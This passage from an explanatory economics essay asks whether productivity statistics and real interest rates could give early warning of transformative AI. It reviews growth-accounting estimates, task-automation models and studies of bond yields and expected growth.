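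If AI were driving the rise, the industries that use it most should have improved most. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, tested this at the Kansas City Fed by combining quarterly productivity figures for each industry with a Census Bureau survey of AI use. Between late 2023 and mid-2025, productivity tended to grow about 2 percentage points a year faster in industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher. That is a large difference, but AI use accounted for only 19 percent of the variation between industries, and industries already improving quickly may well have adopted AI sooner.

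The link almost disappears when the two economists examine which industries produced the national acceleration. AI use accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in how much each industry's contribution had risen since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although manufacturers report using less AI. The gains were also concentrated, since the industries that contributed least, which together make up 64 percent of the economy, added nothing on balance.

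Syverson's comparison of broader sectors gives much the same result. Sectors that used more AI had larger productivity gains, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. The main exception is retail, which used little AI but had a large rise in productivity. Leaving it out more than doubles the correlation, although Syverson warns that dropping an inconvenient observation puts one on "thin statistical ice."

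None of this work reliably estimates how much of the 0.7 points is due to AI use. The evidence is compatible with zero and with a few tenths of a point.

### Surveys and payroll records

Studies of individual firms and workers avoid some of these problems because they can compare users of AI with non-users. They first have to identify the users, and estimates of how many there are differ widely. The Census Bureau's survey, which counts every firm equally, whatever its size, found that just under a fifth of American firms were using AI at the end of 2025, and adoption has grown since. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Bloom et al., 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that about 70 percent of firms used it.

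Use on that scale can still be shallow. The executives spent an average of 1.5 hours a week with AI, and a quarter of them did not use it at all. More than four in five firms reported that AI had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent. These are opinions, and an executive may not notice a productivity gain of one percent. But even though the executives expect AI to have an effect soon, the gain they expect is less than half a percentage point a year.

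Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots might affect, such as accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared how the earnings of users and non-users changed after chatbots appeared. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time, but the effect on earnings and recorded hours was close to zero. The estimates were precise enough to exclude changes of more than a percent or two in the first two years.

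A time saving of 3 percent, too small for most managers to notice, could still matter in the national figures because the American acceleration is also small. If half of all workers saved that much time and turned all of it into extra output, output per hour would rise by 1.5 percent. Spread over three years, that is half a point a year, or most of the acceleration. These assumptions are generous, since the Danish workers were in occupations suited to chatbots and some of them will have used the time for other things.

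Gains are much larger in some narrow settings. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, so they could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15 percent on average, and by more for beginners. Brynjolfsson and two other colleagues later studied employment using records from ADP, a large American payroll company. In the first version of that study, from August 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations showed no such fall. This may be an early sign of AI replacing workers, but young workers in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, and Syverson concludes from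 the wider literature that AI has so far had remarkably little effect on employment in either direction.

### Acemoglu's calculation and its rivals

Several economists have estimated how much today's AI will add to productivity once firms have had time to adopt it. The best-known low estimate is from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT. It uses a standard result in growth accounting that, when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, total factor productivity rises by approximately those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average proportional fall in their cost.

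Acemoglu needed three numbers. He took from earlier research that AI could affect 19.9 percent of tasks, weighted by their economic value. A study of computer vision had found that only about 23 percent of the tasks it considered would be profitable to automate, and he applied that share to all AI over ten years. That leaves 4.6 percent of the economy. For the cost saving, he averaged two experiments, one on writing and one on the customer support agents, and got a 27 percent saving in labour. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4 percent. The result is

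0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

or a gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, less than 0.07 percent a year. Acemoglu then argued that the experiments had used tasks that are easy for AI to learn, with clear measures of success. Allowing for harder tasks brought the gain down to 0.53 percent.

Others have put larger numbers into similar calculations:

| Estimate | Addition to annual growth (percentage points) | Measure |
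|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | under 0.07 | Total factor productivity |
| Congressional Budget Office | about 0.1 | Total factor productivity |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.1 to 0.2 | Total factor productivity |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.07 to 1.24, median 0.68 | Total factor productivity |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 1.1 | Total factor productivity |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 1.8 | Output per hour |
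| Anthropic, early 2026 | 1.0 to 1.2 | Output per hour |

The Canadian bank BMO reported the figures given here for the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on the economy, and for the AI company Anthropic, which BMO notes has a commercial interest in optimistic estimates. The French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel provide a useful comparison with Acemoglu because they kept his formula and changed only the inputs, drawing on other studies of how many tasks AI affects, how many are worth automating and how much each one saves. Their median estimate is about ten times his.

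Anthropic's researchers had the company's model, Claude, estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 of its conversations would have taken without help. The typical estimated time saving was about 80 percent, three times Acemoglu's 27 percent. The researchers also assumed that within ten years firms everywhere would use AI for such tasks, whereas Acemoglu counted only 23 percent of the exposed tasks as worth automating. This difference in adoption multiplies the result by more than four, so it matters somewhat more than the difference in time savings. The later, lower estimate accounts for tasks at which Claude fails.

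Acemoglu's 23 percent is probably the weakest of his three inputs. It comes from research on computer vision, where firms often had to pay for custom systems, and a general language model that a firm can rent by the month has very different costs. Anthropic's 80 percent is also doubtful, because people bring a chatbot the tasks they expect it to do well, and the estimate leaves out the time they spend checking and correcting its work.

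Each of these calculations assumes AI capability stays fixed at a given date's level. Acemoglu's list of exposed tasks dates from 2023, and his estimates of savings come from experiments with chatbots from that time or earlier. Anthropic's estimates are for the models it had at the time. The results therefore estimate how a particular generation of AI will affect the economy as firms adopt it. They don't limit how much a stronger system could do or show when one will be built.

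Suppose AI affected every task in the economy, all of them were profitable to automate, and the cost saving stayed at 14.4 percent. By Acemoglu's formula, productivity would then rise by 14.4 percent over ten years, or about 1.4 percent a year, which would be a historic boom but nowhere near explosive growth. Because this already assumes full adoption, explosive growth would require either AI that does the work with hardly any labour, so that investment can expand the effective workforce, or AI that speeds up research. Acemoglu left out the effect on research because he thought it unlikely to matter much within ten years. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI is largely about automating science, so a forecast that uses it mainly has to estimate how much AI will speed up research.

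## Could productivity growth stay ordinary until shortly before transformative AI?

Slok's joke that AI is missing from the macroeconomic data adapts a remark the economist Robert Solow made in 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Eight years later, American productivity growth roughly doubled. Anyone who expects transformative AI soon can cite that sequence to explain why the figures for 2026 look ordinary. This explanation has several versions, and some fit a forecast of transformative AI within nine years much better than others.

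### Electric motors and computers

In 1900, twenty years after Edison patented the light bulb, only 3 percent of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* takes these figures from the economist Paul David, whose 1990 article compared the dynamo with the computer. At first, factory owners who bought motors used them like steam engines. A steam engine turned a long shaft that drove every machine, so the machines had to stand close to the shaft. With a small motor on each machine, owners could arrange the floor around the flow of work, but first they had to redesign the factory and often build a new one. David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that productivity in American manufacturing accelerated markedly only after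 the First World War, as firms adopted this new kind of factory.

Computers had a similar history. On the figures available in the late 1990s, growth in American output per hour had fallen from 3.4 percent a year in 1948–73 to 1.2 percent in 1979–97, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. One common explanation, which Triplett (1999) reviewed in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, was that computers were too small a part of the economy to matter much, because information-processing equipment made up a small share of GDP and of the capital stock. Something similar may be true of AI, which the executives in the four-country survey used for only 1.5 hours a week.

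In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin distinguishes slow diffusion, where workers and firms have not yet taken up a technology, from slow reorganisation, where they have it but still work in the old way. He doubts that slow diffusion is the main reason for AI's small economic effects so far, and finds slow reorganisation more plausible. When Microsoft gave an AI assistant to some workers and not to others, those who used it spent much less time on email but just as long in meetings, because the assistant could not coordinate with colleagues for them.

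He also mentions a simpler possibility, that AI benchmarks exaggerate how much of a real job AI can do because they mostly consist of tasks with checkable answers. If that is the main reason for the gap between AI's benchmark scores and its economic effects, the productivity statistics are not missing anything.

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* predicts that any lasting effect of language models will take years to appear in output or productivity data. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson go further in a chapter on the modern version of Solow's paradox, arguing that optimism about a technology is compatible with disappointing statistics and that we should expect both while an economy restructures. Their argument answers the objection that weak statistics refute optimism, but it doesn't support optimism, because the statistics would look just as flat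 if the optimists were wrong.

### Investment that the accounts leave out

The restructuring can make productivity look worse than it is. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a day, and it assigns five of them to redesign its procedures around AI. Output falls to 95 units, so measured productivity falls by 5 percent. The firm has also produced a better way of working, but statisticians do not record it. When the redesign is finished, the five go back to their old jobs and the firm makes 106 units a day. Measured productivity then rises by 11.6 percent, which overstates the gain because statisticians count the 100 workers as inputs but not the new procedures, which are also an asset.

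Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, named this pattern after its shape, a dip followed by a rise. A simplified version of the accounting holds recorded labour and capital constant. Official figures then understate productivity growth by

*u*[*g*(*U*) − *g*(*Y*)] − *s* *g*(*N*),

where *Y* is measured output, *U* is unrecorded investment, *u* is that investment's share of true output, *N* is the stock of unrecorded capital and *s* is the share of income it earns. The first term is large while firms are rapidly stepping up their hidden investment. The second term takes over once the hidden capital is producing things. A constant share of hidden investment does not make growth look too low, so the J-curve can only explain weak figures during a build-up.

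Brynjolfsson and his colleagues applied the method to computer hardware and software and found that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official level. If that gap took thirty years to develop, true growth was about half a percentage point a year higher than official growth. That is a large difference in ordinary productivity debates but tiny compared with explosive growth. For true growth of 30 percent to look like 2 percent, an economy that started with no hidden investment would have to put more than a fifth of its output into such investment in the first year and almost two fifths in the second. A J-curve could therefore hide the early stages of a boom, but not explosive growth that was already under way. American productivity has also grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, so if AI is causing a dip, something else is more than offsetting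 it.

Official figures also miss some output. Economists have long complained that these figures measure services poorly, but Nordhaus's calculation for consumer technology suggested that such errors are modest. Health could be a larger omission. In Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Timothy Taylor suggests that AI-assisted medical research might give the average person several more decades of healthy life, which could matter more than anything AI does to economic growth. GDP would capture little of that benefit.

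Coey (2025) argues in *Beware arguments from cost disease* that when AI improves some industries quickly, Baumol's cost disease can make aggregate growth stagnate, even though AI has radically changed broad parts of the economy and people live much better. Growth might then stay ordinary both before and after transformative AI. This is a reason to doubt that explosive growth is the right benchmark, but it does not support forecasts of explosive growth by 2036.

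### Tasks that hold back the rest

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, put Baumol's cost disease into a model of automation. The economy needs many different tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing less of another. Machines do a fraction *f* of the tasks and people do the rest. If capital *K* and labour *L* spread evenly over their tasks, output is

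*Y* = *A*[*f*(*K*/*f*)^ρ + (1 − *f*)(*L*/(1 − *f*))^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where *A* is general productivity and ρ is a negative number. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1/(1 − ρ), which is below one.

The extreme case is easier to follow. When tasks cannot replace each other at all, output depends only on whichever task gets the least done. If machines are plentiful and cost nothing, the scarce tasks are the ones people do, and with *A* and *L* constant,

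*Y* ∝ 1/(1 − *f*), and *g*(*Y*) = *f*′/(1 − *f*),

where *f*′ is the fraction of all tasks automated each year. Imagine 100 workers spread over ten tasks, ten workers to each. If machines take over five of the tasks, each remaining task gets 20 workers and output doubles. If machines take over nine, all 100 workers do the last one and output is ten times what it was.

In this model, we can infer the ratio of *f*′ to 1 − *f* from growth, but not *f* itself. If machines take over 2 percent of the *remaining* tasks each year, output grows by 2 percent a year whether people still do nearly all tasks or hardly any. Starting from zero, machines would be doing 63 percent of tasks after 50 years and 90 percent after 115, with no change in growth. Capital's share of income, one of Nordhaus's indicators, may be no more informative. In a simulation of the less extreme model, Aghion and his colleagues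 found that this share levelled off at about a third while the fraction of automated tasks approached 100 percent, because the automated work had become so cheap.

The American record may fit this description. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, which means they took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. To get these figures, they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken them over. They call this measurement "heroic", and the exact numbers deserve little trust. But the pattern would explain why income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, as Taylor notes, without a lasting acceleration from electrification, antibiotics or the internet.

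Halperin would like the government to measure *f* directly by testing AI models on the roughly 19,000 tasks in O*NET, an official database of what American workers do. Such a measure could move years before productivity did.

### Gradual and sudden automation

How much warning economic data would provide depends on how *f* changes over time. The table compares two paths in the extreme model. On the first, *f* rises evenly from zero to one over fifty years. On the second, it stays at a tenth until three years before the end, then rises evenly to one. Growth from other sources would be additional.

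| Years before full automation | Gradual: tasks automated (%) | Gradual: growth (% a year) | Sudden: tasks automated (%) | Sudden: growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 60 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 90 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 94 | 33 | 10 | 33, as automation resumes |
| 1 | 98 | 100 | 70 | 100 |

On the gradual path, growth reaches 10 percent a decade before transformative AI arrives, which is too fast to be mistaken for an ordinary boom. On the sudden path, the national accounts would still show no sign of the change four years before it arrives.

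The two growth rates are identical during the last three years. When *f* rises by the same amount each year until it reaches one, growth equals one divided by the number of years left. American output per hour rose by 2.4 percent over the past year. If all of that growth came from automation at a steady pace, full automation would be about 42 years away. Full automation by 2036 would therefore require the pace of automation to increase sharply.

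The sudden path also needs a lot of capital. A shortage of machines limits output unless there are at least *f*/(1 − *f*) units of capital per worker, where one unit does as much as one worker. That requirement rises 21-fold as *f* goes from 10 to 70 percent. If the extra capital is mostly software running on existing computers, this may not be much of an obstacle. If it means robots, mines and power stations, firms would have to build them first, and a construction boom on that scale would appear in investment figures even while productivity stayed flat.

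Fully fixed proportions between tasks are an exaggeration. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 and ask what would happen if AI did some tasks infinitely well while everything else stayed the same. Output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where *s* is those tasks' share of costs and σ is the elasticity. Unlimited free software, at about 2 percent of GDP, would add less than 1 percent. Unlimited cognitive work, which they put at half of labour's income and a third of GDP, would add about 19 percent. That is less than a single year of explosive growth, from AI that would roughly meet Karnofsky's test of doing work worth half of all wages.

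The 19 percent figure probably underestimates the eventual gain, because the calculation assumes that displaced office workers produce nothing elsewhere. In the simpler model, they all move to the remaining tasks, and freeing half of the workforce doubles output if there is enough equipment. But workers need time to retrain, for example from accountant to electrician, so 19 percent may be the better guide to the first year or two.

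In the version of Jones and Tonetti's model where automation and research reinforce each other, growth speeds up slowly, reaching only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. They ran this version with three endings: machines eventually do everything, people always keep about 3 percent of tasks, or people's share shrinks forever without reaching zero. The first ends in explosive growth and the second in near-stagnation, yet the three growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Economic statistics from such a world would provide almost no evidence about which ending to expect, but none of the endings brings explosive growth before 2036.

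They also consider a world in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth in income per person then starts at 4.2 percent in 2020, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Growth explodes before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Recent American productivity growth is well below the starting rate, so the economy does not appear to be on this path. Even this path would not reach 30 percent growth by 2036.

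### The same delays would hold back the transformation

A sceptic can reasonably reply that firms may take decades to reorganise around AI, as they did to rebuild their factories around electric motors, and that if they do, AI cannot transform the economy in nine years. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of the weak links, "which delays the large gains." Taylor, summarising the published version, expects modest effects on growth for at least a decade or two.

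If AI's effects are delayed as electricity's were, today's flat productivity statistics are weaker evidence about its eventual importance, but explosive growth by 2036 is also less likely. Productivity growth in manufacturing accelerated about forty years after the light bulb, and the same delay from the release of ChatGPT would last until 2062. The eventual gains from earlier technologies were also modest compared with the growth expected from transformative AI, even during the computer and internet boom.

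This reply works if the causes of delay would slow AI of any capability. Taylor mentions land and natural resources, which AI cannot create, and the time organisations and political systems need to change. A better model does not shorten a planning inquiry, and a hospital may insist on the same trials for an AI-designed drug as for any other. If obstacles like these account for most of the lag, someone who expects explosive growth within nine years cannot use the lag to explain away ordinary productivity growth today.

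This argument is weaker against forecasts about the technology itself, such as Open Philanthropy's, although slow adoption before 2036 might leave developers with less money and experience.

### AI that does the reorganising, or the research

Engineers and managers had to redesign factories around the electric motor, and much of the forty-year delay was the time they took to learn how. Halperin's own counterpoint to this history, in the Future of Life Institute interview, is the "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that could take over a remote employee's job without any change to the firm's procedures. It would read the same documents and emails and deal with the same colleagues. Firms might gain little from today's AI because they have to rearrange work around its weaknesses, and then gain a great deal from a later system that does not require this. In that case, the lag for current AI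 would be a poor guide to the lag for later systems, and productivity growth could look ordinary until such a system arrived.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, lists several features of this kind that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out. Investment could expand the stock of digital workers, whereas the human workforce grows slowly. Inventors would also concentrate on the bottlenecks, because the last tasks that need people would be the most profitable to automate. In the model, new ideas instead improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern. Coey admits that proposing such extensions is much easier than building them, and nobody has yet shown how far they would shorten the delay. They would shorten it least for physical work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of jobs likely to need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and looking after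 a confused patient through the night.

Research is the other area where a large change could go unnoticed in the national accounts. An activity making up half a percent of GDP could triple in a year and add only one percentage point to growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has just revised its estimate of one quarter's productivity growth by more than that. AI could therefore take over most of the work of developing AI while measured productivity growth stayed within its normal range.

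In Aghion and colleagues' model, what follows depends on whether the automation of research is complete. While some research tasks still need people, those tasks limit the flow of ideas. A one-time advance in automation then raises the level of output without permanently raising its growth rate. A steady advance does raise growth, because a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If machines do every research task, however, new ideas appear at the rate

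*A*′ = *K* *A*^φ,

where *A* is now the stock of ideas and *K* is capital. More ideas produce more output, more output pays for more capital, and the capital produces further ideas. When φ is positive, growth accelerates so fast that output becomes infinite on a finite date. No real economy could do that, but the equation shows how a complete handover of research might end a long period of steady growth.

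A feedback loop that gains strength smoothly from today's growth rate would still take decades. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for the years until such a process explodes:

*T* = 1/[(Φ − 1)*g*],

where *g* is initial growth and Φ measures the strength of the feedback. In their computer-industry version, Φ is 2.06 and *g* is 4.2 percent, which gives about 23 years. Starting from 2.4 percent, the same feedback would take 39 years. An explosion in nine years would need Φ − 1 to be more than four times as large. Forecasters who expect explosive growth by 2036 therefore have to argue that AI will change the process itself, and Coey gives a reason to think it might. The model lumps all ideas together, so it cannot represent AI that improves mainly by working on AI.

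Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes a similar forecast for a later date. It predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones, because it predicts earlier automation. Productivity data for 2026 can hardly settle that disagreement, which is about what AI will be able to do in the 2030s.

Bottlenecks may offer little protection against harm from AI. Jones points out that damage to one link can break a whole chain, so the weak links that slow AI's benefits could bring its dangers sooner. His example is someone using AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. An attacker does not need to wait for firms to reorganise, so such a disaster could come after years of ordinary productivity growth.

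## Why would expecting transformative AI raise real interest rates?

Productivity statistics measure past output, so they may give little warning of a late, sudden change. The price of a 30-year bond depends on what investors expect over the next 30 years, so it could respond long before output does. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish based their 2023 forum post on this difference. They later expanded it into an academic paper, which is also a chapter of Halperin (2024), an MIT doctoral thesis. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) cites a 2026 version.

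If people expect AI to bring riches or extinction, they save less, and borrowers have to offer lenders a higher real interest rate. This is standard economic theory, but the evidence for it is mixed.

### The Ramsey rule

Imagine someone who consumes *C*₀ this year and expects to consume *C*₁ next year, which is more by a fraction *g*. Lending a dollar means giving up a dollar of consumption now for 1 + *r* dollars next year. Extra dollars matter less to people who already have more, and economists usually assume that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to *C*^(−σ). If σ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. If σ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. People also give next year less weight because they are impatient and might die, which ρ measures. They have no reason to save more or less when the cost of lending equals the benefit:

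*C*₀^(−σ) = [(1 + *r*)/(1 + ρ)] *C*₁^(−σ).

Rearranging gives

1 + *r* = (1 + ρ)(1 + *g*)^σ,

and for small numbers this is close to the Ramsey rule,

*r* = ρ + σ*g*.

A person who expects to be rich next year can borrow and start spending now, but a whole economy cannot, because next year's goods do not exist yet. If everyone tries to borrow at once, the real interest rate rises until people are content to consume what is available.

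Chow and colleagues set σ at 1 and ρ at 0.01. With growth of 2 percent a year, the real rate is 3 percent. If everyone were certain that growth would be 30 percent, the real rate would be 31 percent. Someone who consumes $100 this year and $130 next year values an extra dollar next year at 100/130, or 77 cents today. Impatience lowers this to 76 cents, so that person will lend a dollar only if they get back about $1.31 next year.

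The size of the effect depends heavily on σ. Chow and colleagues report that economists usually choose values equivalent to between 0.5 and 5. (Their paper uses σ for the inverse of this number and so writes the rule as *r* = ρ + *g*/σ.)

| σ | Real rate with 2% growth (%) | Real rate with 30% growth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 | 31 |
| 2 | 5 | 61 |
| 5 | 11 | 151 |

The rule predicts the level of interest rates poorly. A σ of 5 implies a real rate of 11 percent in an ordinary year, and even a σ of 1 implies one well above the American 30-year rate of 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this known problem and attribute it partly to people saving as a precaution. They rely instead on the *change* in the rate when expected growth changes.

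A bond's maturity matters because its yield reflects average growth over its whole life. Suppose everyone knew that growth would stay at 2 percent for nine years and then jump to 30 percent. With σ at 1, a ten-year bond would yield about 6 percent today and a 30-year bond about 23 percent, even though growth would not rise until the mid-2030s. It would make little difference whether growth accelerated gradually or all at once, as long as people ended up much richer before the bond matured.

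The same relationship between growth and rates appears in more realistic models. If people cannot borrow freely and face risks to their own incomes, Chow and colleagues note, the real rate is lower at every growth rate but in the standard case still rises by σ points for each point of growth. Households do not even need to foresee the change if financial investors do. Uncertainty about growth pulls the other way. If *v* is the variance of growth, the rule becomes

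*r* = ρ + σ*g* − ½σ²*v*,

because people save more to protect themselves against bad outcomes. With σ at 1 and growth that typically varies by 2 percentage points, the last term is only 0.02 points. If growth varied by 20 points, it would be 2 points. Some models of AI make this term, or the unequal distribution of AI's gains, large enough to reverse the result.

Greater demand for capital would also raise real rates. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin cites a bond of about $27 billion that Meta sold while building data centres, and thinks such borrowing is probably already pushing rates up. In a February 2026 speech quoted by Christensen and Rudebusch, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr argued that AI would raise real rates because firms would invest more and households, expecting higher wages, would save less. He had already slightly raised his estimate of the natural rate, the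 real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Kevin Warsh, now the Fed's chair, expects AI to hold down costs and inflation, which would allow lower real rates for some time.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gives another reason for rates to rise. In its model, AI takes over labour income, and each household's share of the new income depends on its wealth when AI arrives. Households compete for wealth before then, which substantially raises interest rates. Maresca has since also built the model, reported by Marginal Revolution, in which rates can fall.

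### Expected extinction

If there is a chance δ that humanity will die out within a year, a lender must allow for the possibility that nobody will be alive to repay the loan or spend the money. The condition for lending becomes

1 + *r* = (1 + ρ)(1 + *g*)^σ/(1 − δ).

Chow and colleagues illustrate this with someone who sees a 50 percent chance of extinction next year, expects their income to stay the same if they survive, and has no other reason to discount the future. That person will lend $10 only for a promise of $20, a real interest rate of 100 percent. A risk of 1 percent a year adds about one percentage point to the rate. In the Ramsey rule, this risk is part of ρ, so the result does not depend on σ or on how people value extra consumption when they are rich.

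The result applies only to disasters that kill nearly everyone. People who expect a war or depression that would leave them poor but alive have more reason to save, which tends to lower real rates. So if investors mainly feared that AI would cause mass unemployment or a severe cyberattack, real rates could fall.

Nobody has measured how real interest rates respond to the risk of human extinction, so Chow and colleagues use studies of how individuals respond to the risk of their own death. In Malawi, Baranov and Kohler compared places and periods with and without a new AIDS treatment. Where the treatment raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. In another study there, researchers found that many people were too pessimistic about their chances of survival. When the researchers gave people accurate information, those people invested more in crops and livestock.

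Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey studied people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that reduces life expectancy to about 60. Those who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In American surveys, people who expected to die sooner also saved less, even after researchers adjusted for cognitive ability and attitudes to risk.

Studies of the Cold War are closer to the case of extinction, since everyone faced the danger at once. Chow and colleagues cite a few papers in which people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less, but consider this evidence severely limited. In a later paper, they describe the main survey, of 431 Americans in 1990, as finding that such people saved more. This is probably a mistake, because the survey article's title refers to "diminished expectations of nuclear war and increased personal savings."

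All this supports the idea that people save less when they expect to have less time to use the money. It doesn't show the effect on interest rates, because one person's lower saving barely affects the market. People who expect to die soon may also still save to leave money to their children, but they would lose that reason if they expected their children to die too. Studies of individual deaths may therefore understate how people would respond if they expected extinction. But people may respond much less to reading that some researchers fear AI than to learning that they carry a fatal gene, because the threat from AI is much less definite.

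### Bonds compared with shares

Chow and colleagues prefer bonds to shares as a measure of what investors expect from AI, mainly because real rates should rise whether investors expect AI to bring riches or extinction. Shares in AI companies would be worthless if everyone died, so an investor who thought both outcomes likely might pay an ordinary price for them.

Even if AI turns out well, the profits may not go to shareholders. Governments might nationalise the leading company, or the company might have promised to give away profits above some limit. The company that develops transformative AI may also be privately held, and then no share index would fully reflect its prospects.

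Faster growth can also make shares cheaper. In the simplest case, where dividends grow at the same rate *g* as the economy forever, a share's price is its dividend divided by *r* − *g*. Substituting the Ramsey rule gives

price/dividend = 1/[ρ + (σ − 1)*g*].

If σ is 1, growth has no effect on this ratio, because the higher interest rate exactly offsets the higher future dividends. If σ is 2 and ρ is 0.01, raising growth from 2 to 5 percent cuts the price from 33 times the dividend to 17 times. If σ is below 1, faster growth raises the price. One sentence in the November 2023 paper reverses this condition, but the example after it is correct. Researchers disagree about whether σ is above or below 1, and therefore about whether faster growth should raise or lower share prices.

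### Growth and real rates in the data

Most earlier research estimated real rates by subtracting forecast inflation from the yield on ordinary bonds. Chow and colleagues mainly use inflation-linked bonds, which avoid this step. They took the yield on the last trading day of each year and compared it with economic growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years. The data cover the United States since 1999, Britain since 1985, Canada since 1991 and Australia since 1995. Higher yields tended to precede faster growth, and in the line they fitted to the ten-year results, each extra percentage point of yield went with about one extra point of growth. That line predicts annual growth of 2.6 percent for the United States after 2022, when its yield was 1.6 percent, and 0.7 percent for Britain, whose yield was −0.2 percent.

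This comparison contains much less information than one might expect from the number of points on the charts. The American data cover only 14 ten-year periods, starting at the end of each year from 1999 to 2012, and consecutive periods share nine years. Growth in the four countries also tends to move together. Real rates fell over much of the period while populations aged and retirements lengthened, either of which could have lowered rates without any change in expected growth. Chow and colleagues point out most of these problems and ran no formal statistical tests on this comparison. They found a similar pattern for ordinary bonds in 39 countries, with data going back as far as 1954, but give it less weight because inflation affects both those yields and the growth figures.

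The 2023 paper adds a better test, based on forecasts that professional economists made at the time. The company Consensus Economics surveyed them about growth and inflation over the next ten years in 89 countries, twice a year at first and quarterly from 2014. Chow and colleagues compared the growth forecasts with real rates, after subtracting an estimate of each government's default risk from those rates. The table shows the average difference in the real rate, in percentage points, for each extra point of expected growth.

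| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds: consumption growth | Inflation-linked bonds: GDP growth | Ordinary bonds: consumption growth | Ordinary bonds: GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Changes between surveys | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Changes over two years | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Changes over five years | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Every estimate is positive, and all but one are statistically significant. The comparisons of changes are more convincing than the comparison of levels, because lasting differences between countries cannot produce their results. On average, the real rate is about half a percentage point higher for each extra point of expected growth, roughly half the effect in the calibration with σ = 1.

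Changes in expected growth account for only 1 to 10 percent of the variation in changes in real rates. Something else could also affect both expected growth and real rates, such as a financial crisis that makes forecasters gloomy and leads investors to buy safe bonds.

A third test was meant to address this problem using patents. News of valuable patents can raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to monetary policy or financial conditions, so a rise in real rates after such news would be better evidence that higher expected growth causes higher rates. The introduction to the 2023 paper mentions this test as if it had succeeded, but the section on it has only a short description and the words "In progress." An abstract from December 2024, reprinted in Climateer Invest's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), states that higher expected growth does cause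 higher real rates. It attributes this finding to the cross-country data and does not mention patents.

### Why earlier studies found little connection

Several studies of longer periods reached different conclusions. James Hamilton and three colleagues, using data going back to the nineteenth century, found a much looser connection between growth and real rates than most economists had assumed. Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West, using American data mostly from 1890 to 2016, found no positive correlation between productivity growth and safe real rates. Claudio Borio and colleagues found no consistent link across 19 countries since 1870. Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *A short disquisition on Cowen's Third Law* (2022), discusses his law that "all propositions about real interest rates are wrong." His *Cowen's Third Law, illustrated* (2024) quotes a passage in which Kenneth Rogoff, Barbara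 Rossi and Paul Schmelzing concluded that productivity was not a convincing driver of real rates over long spans.

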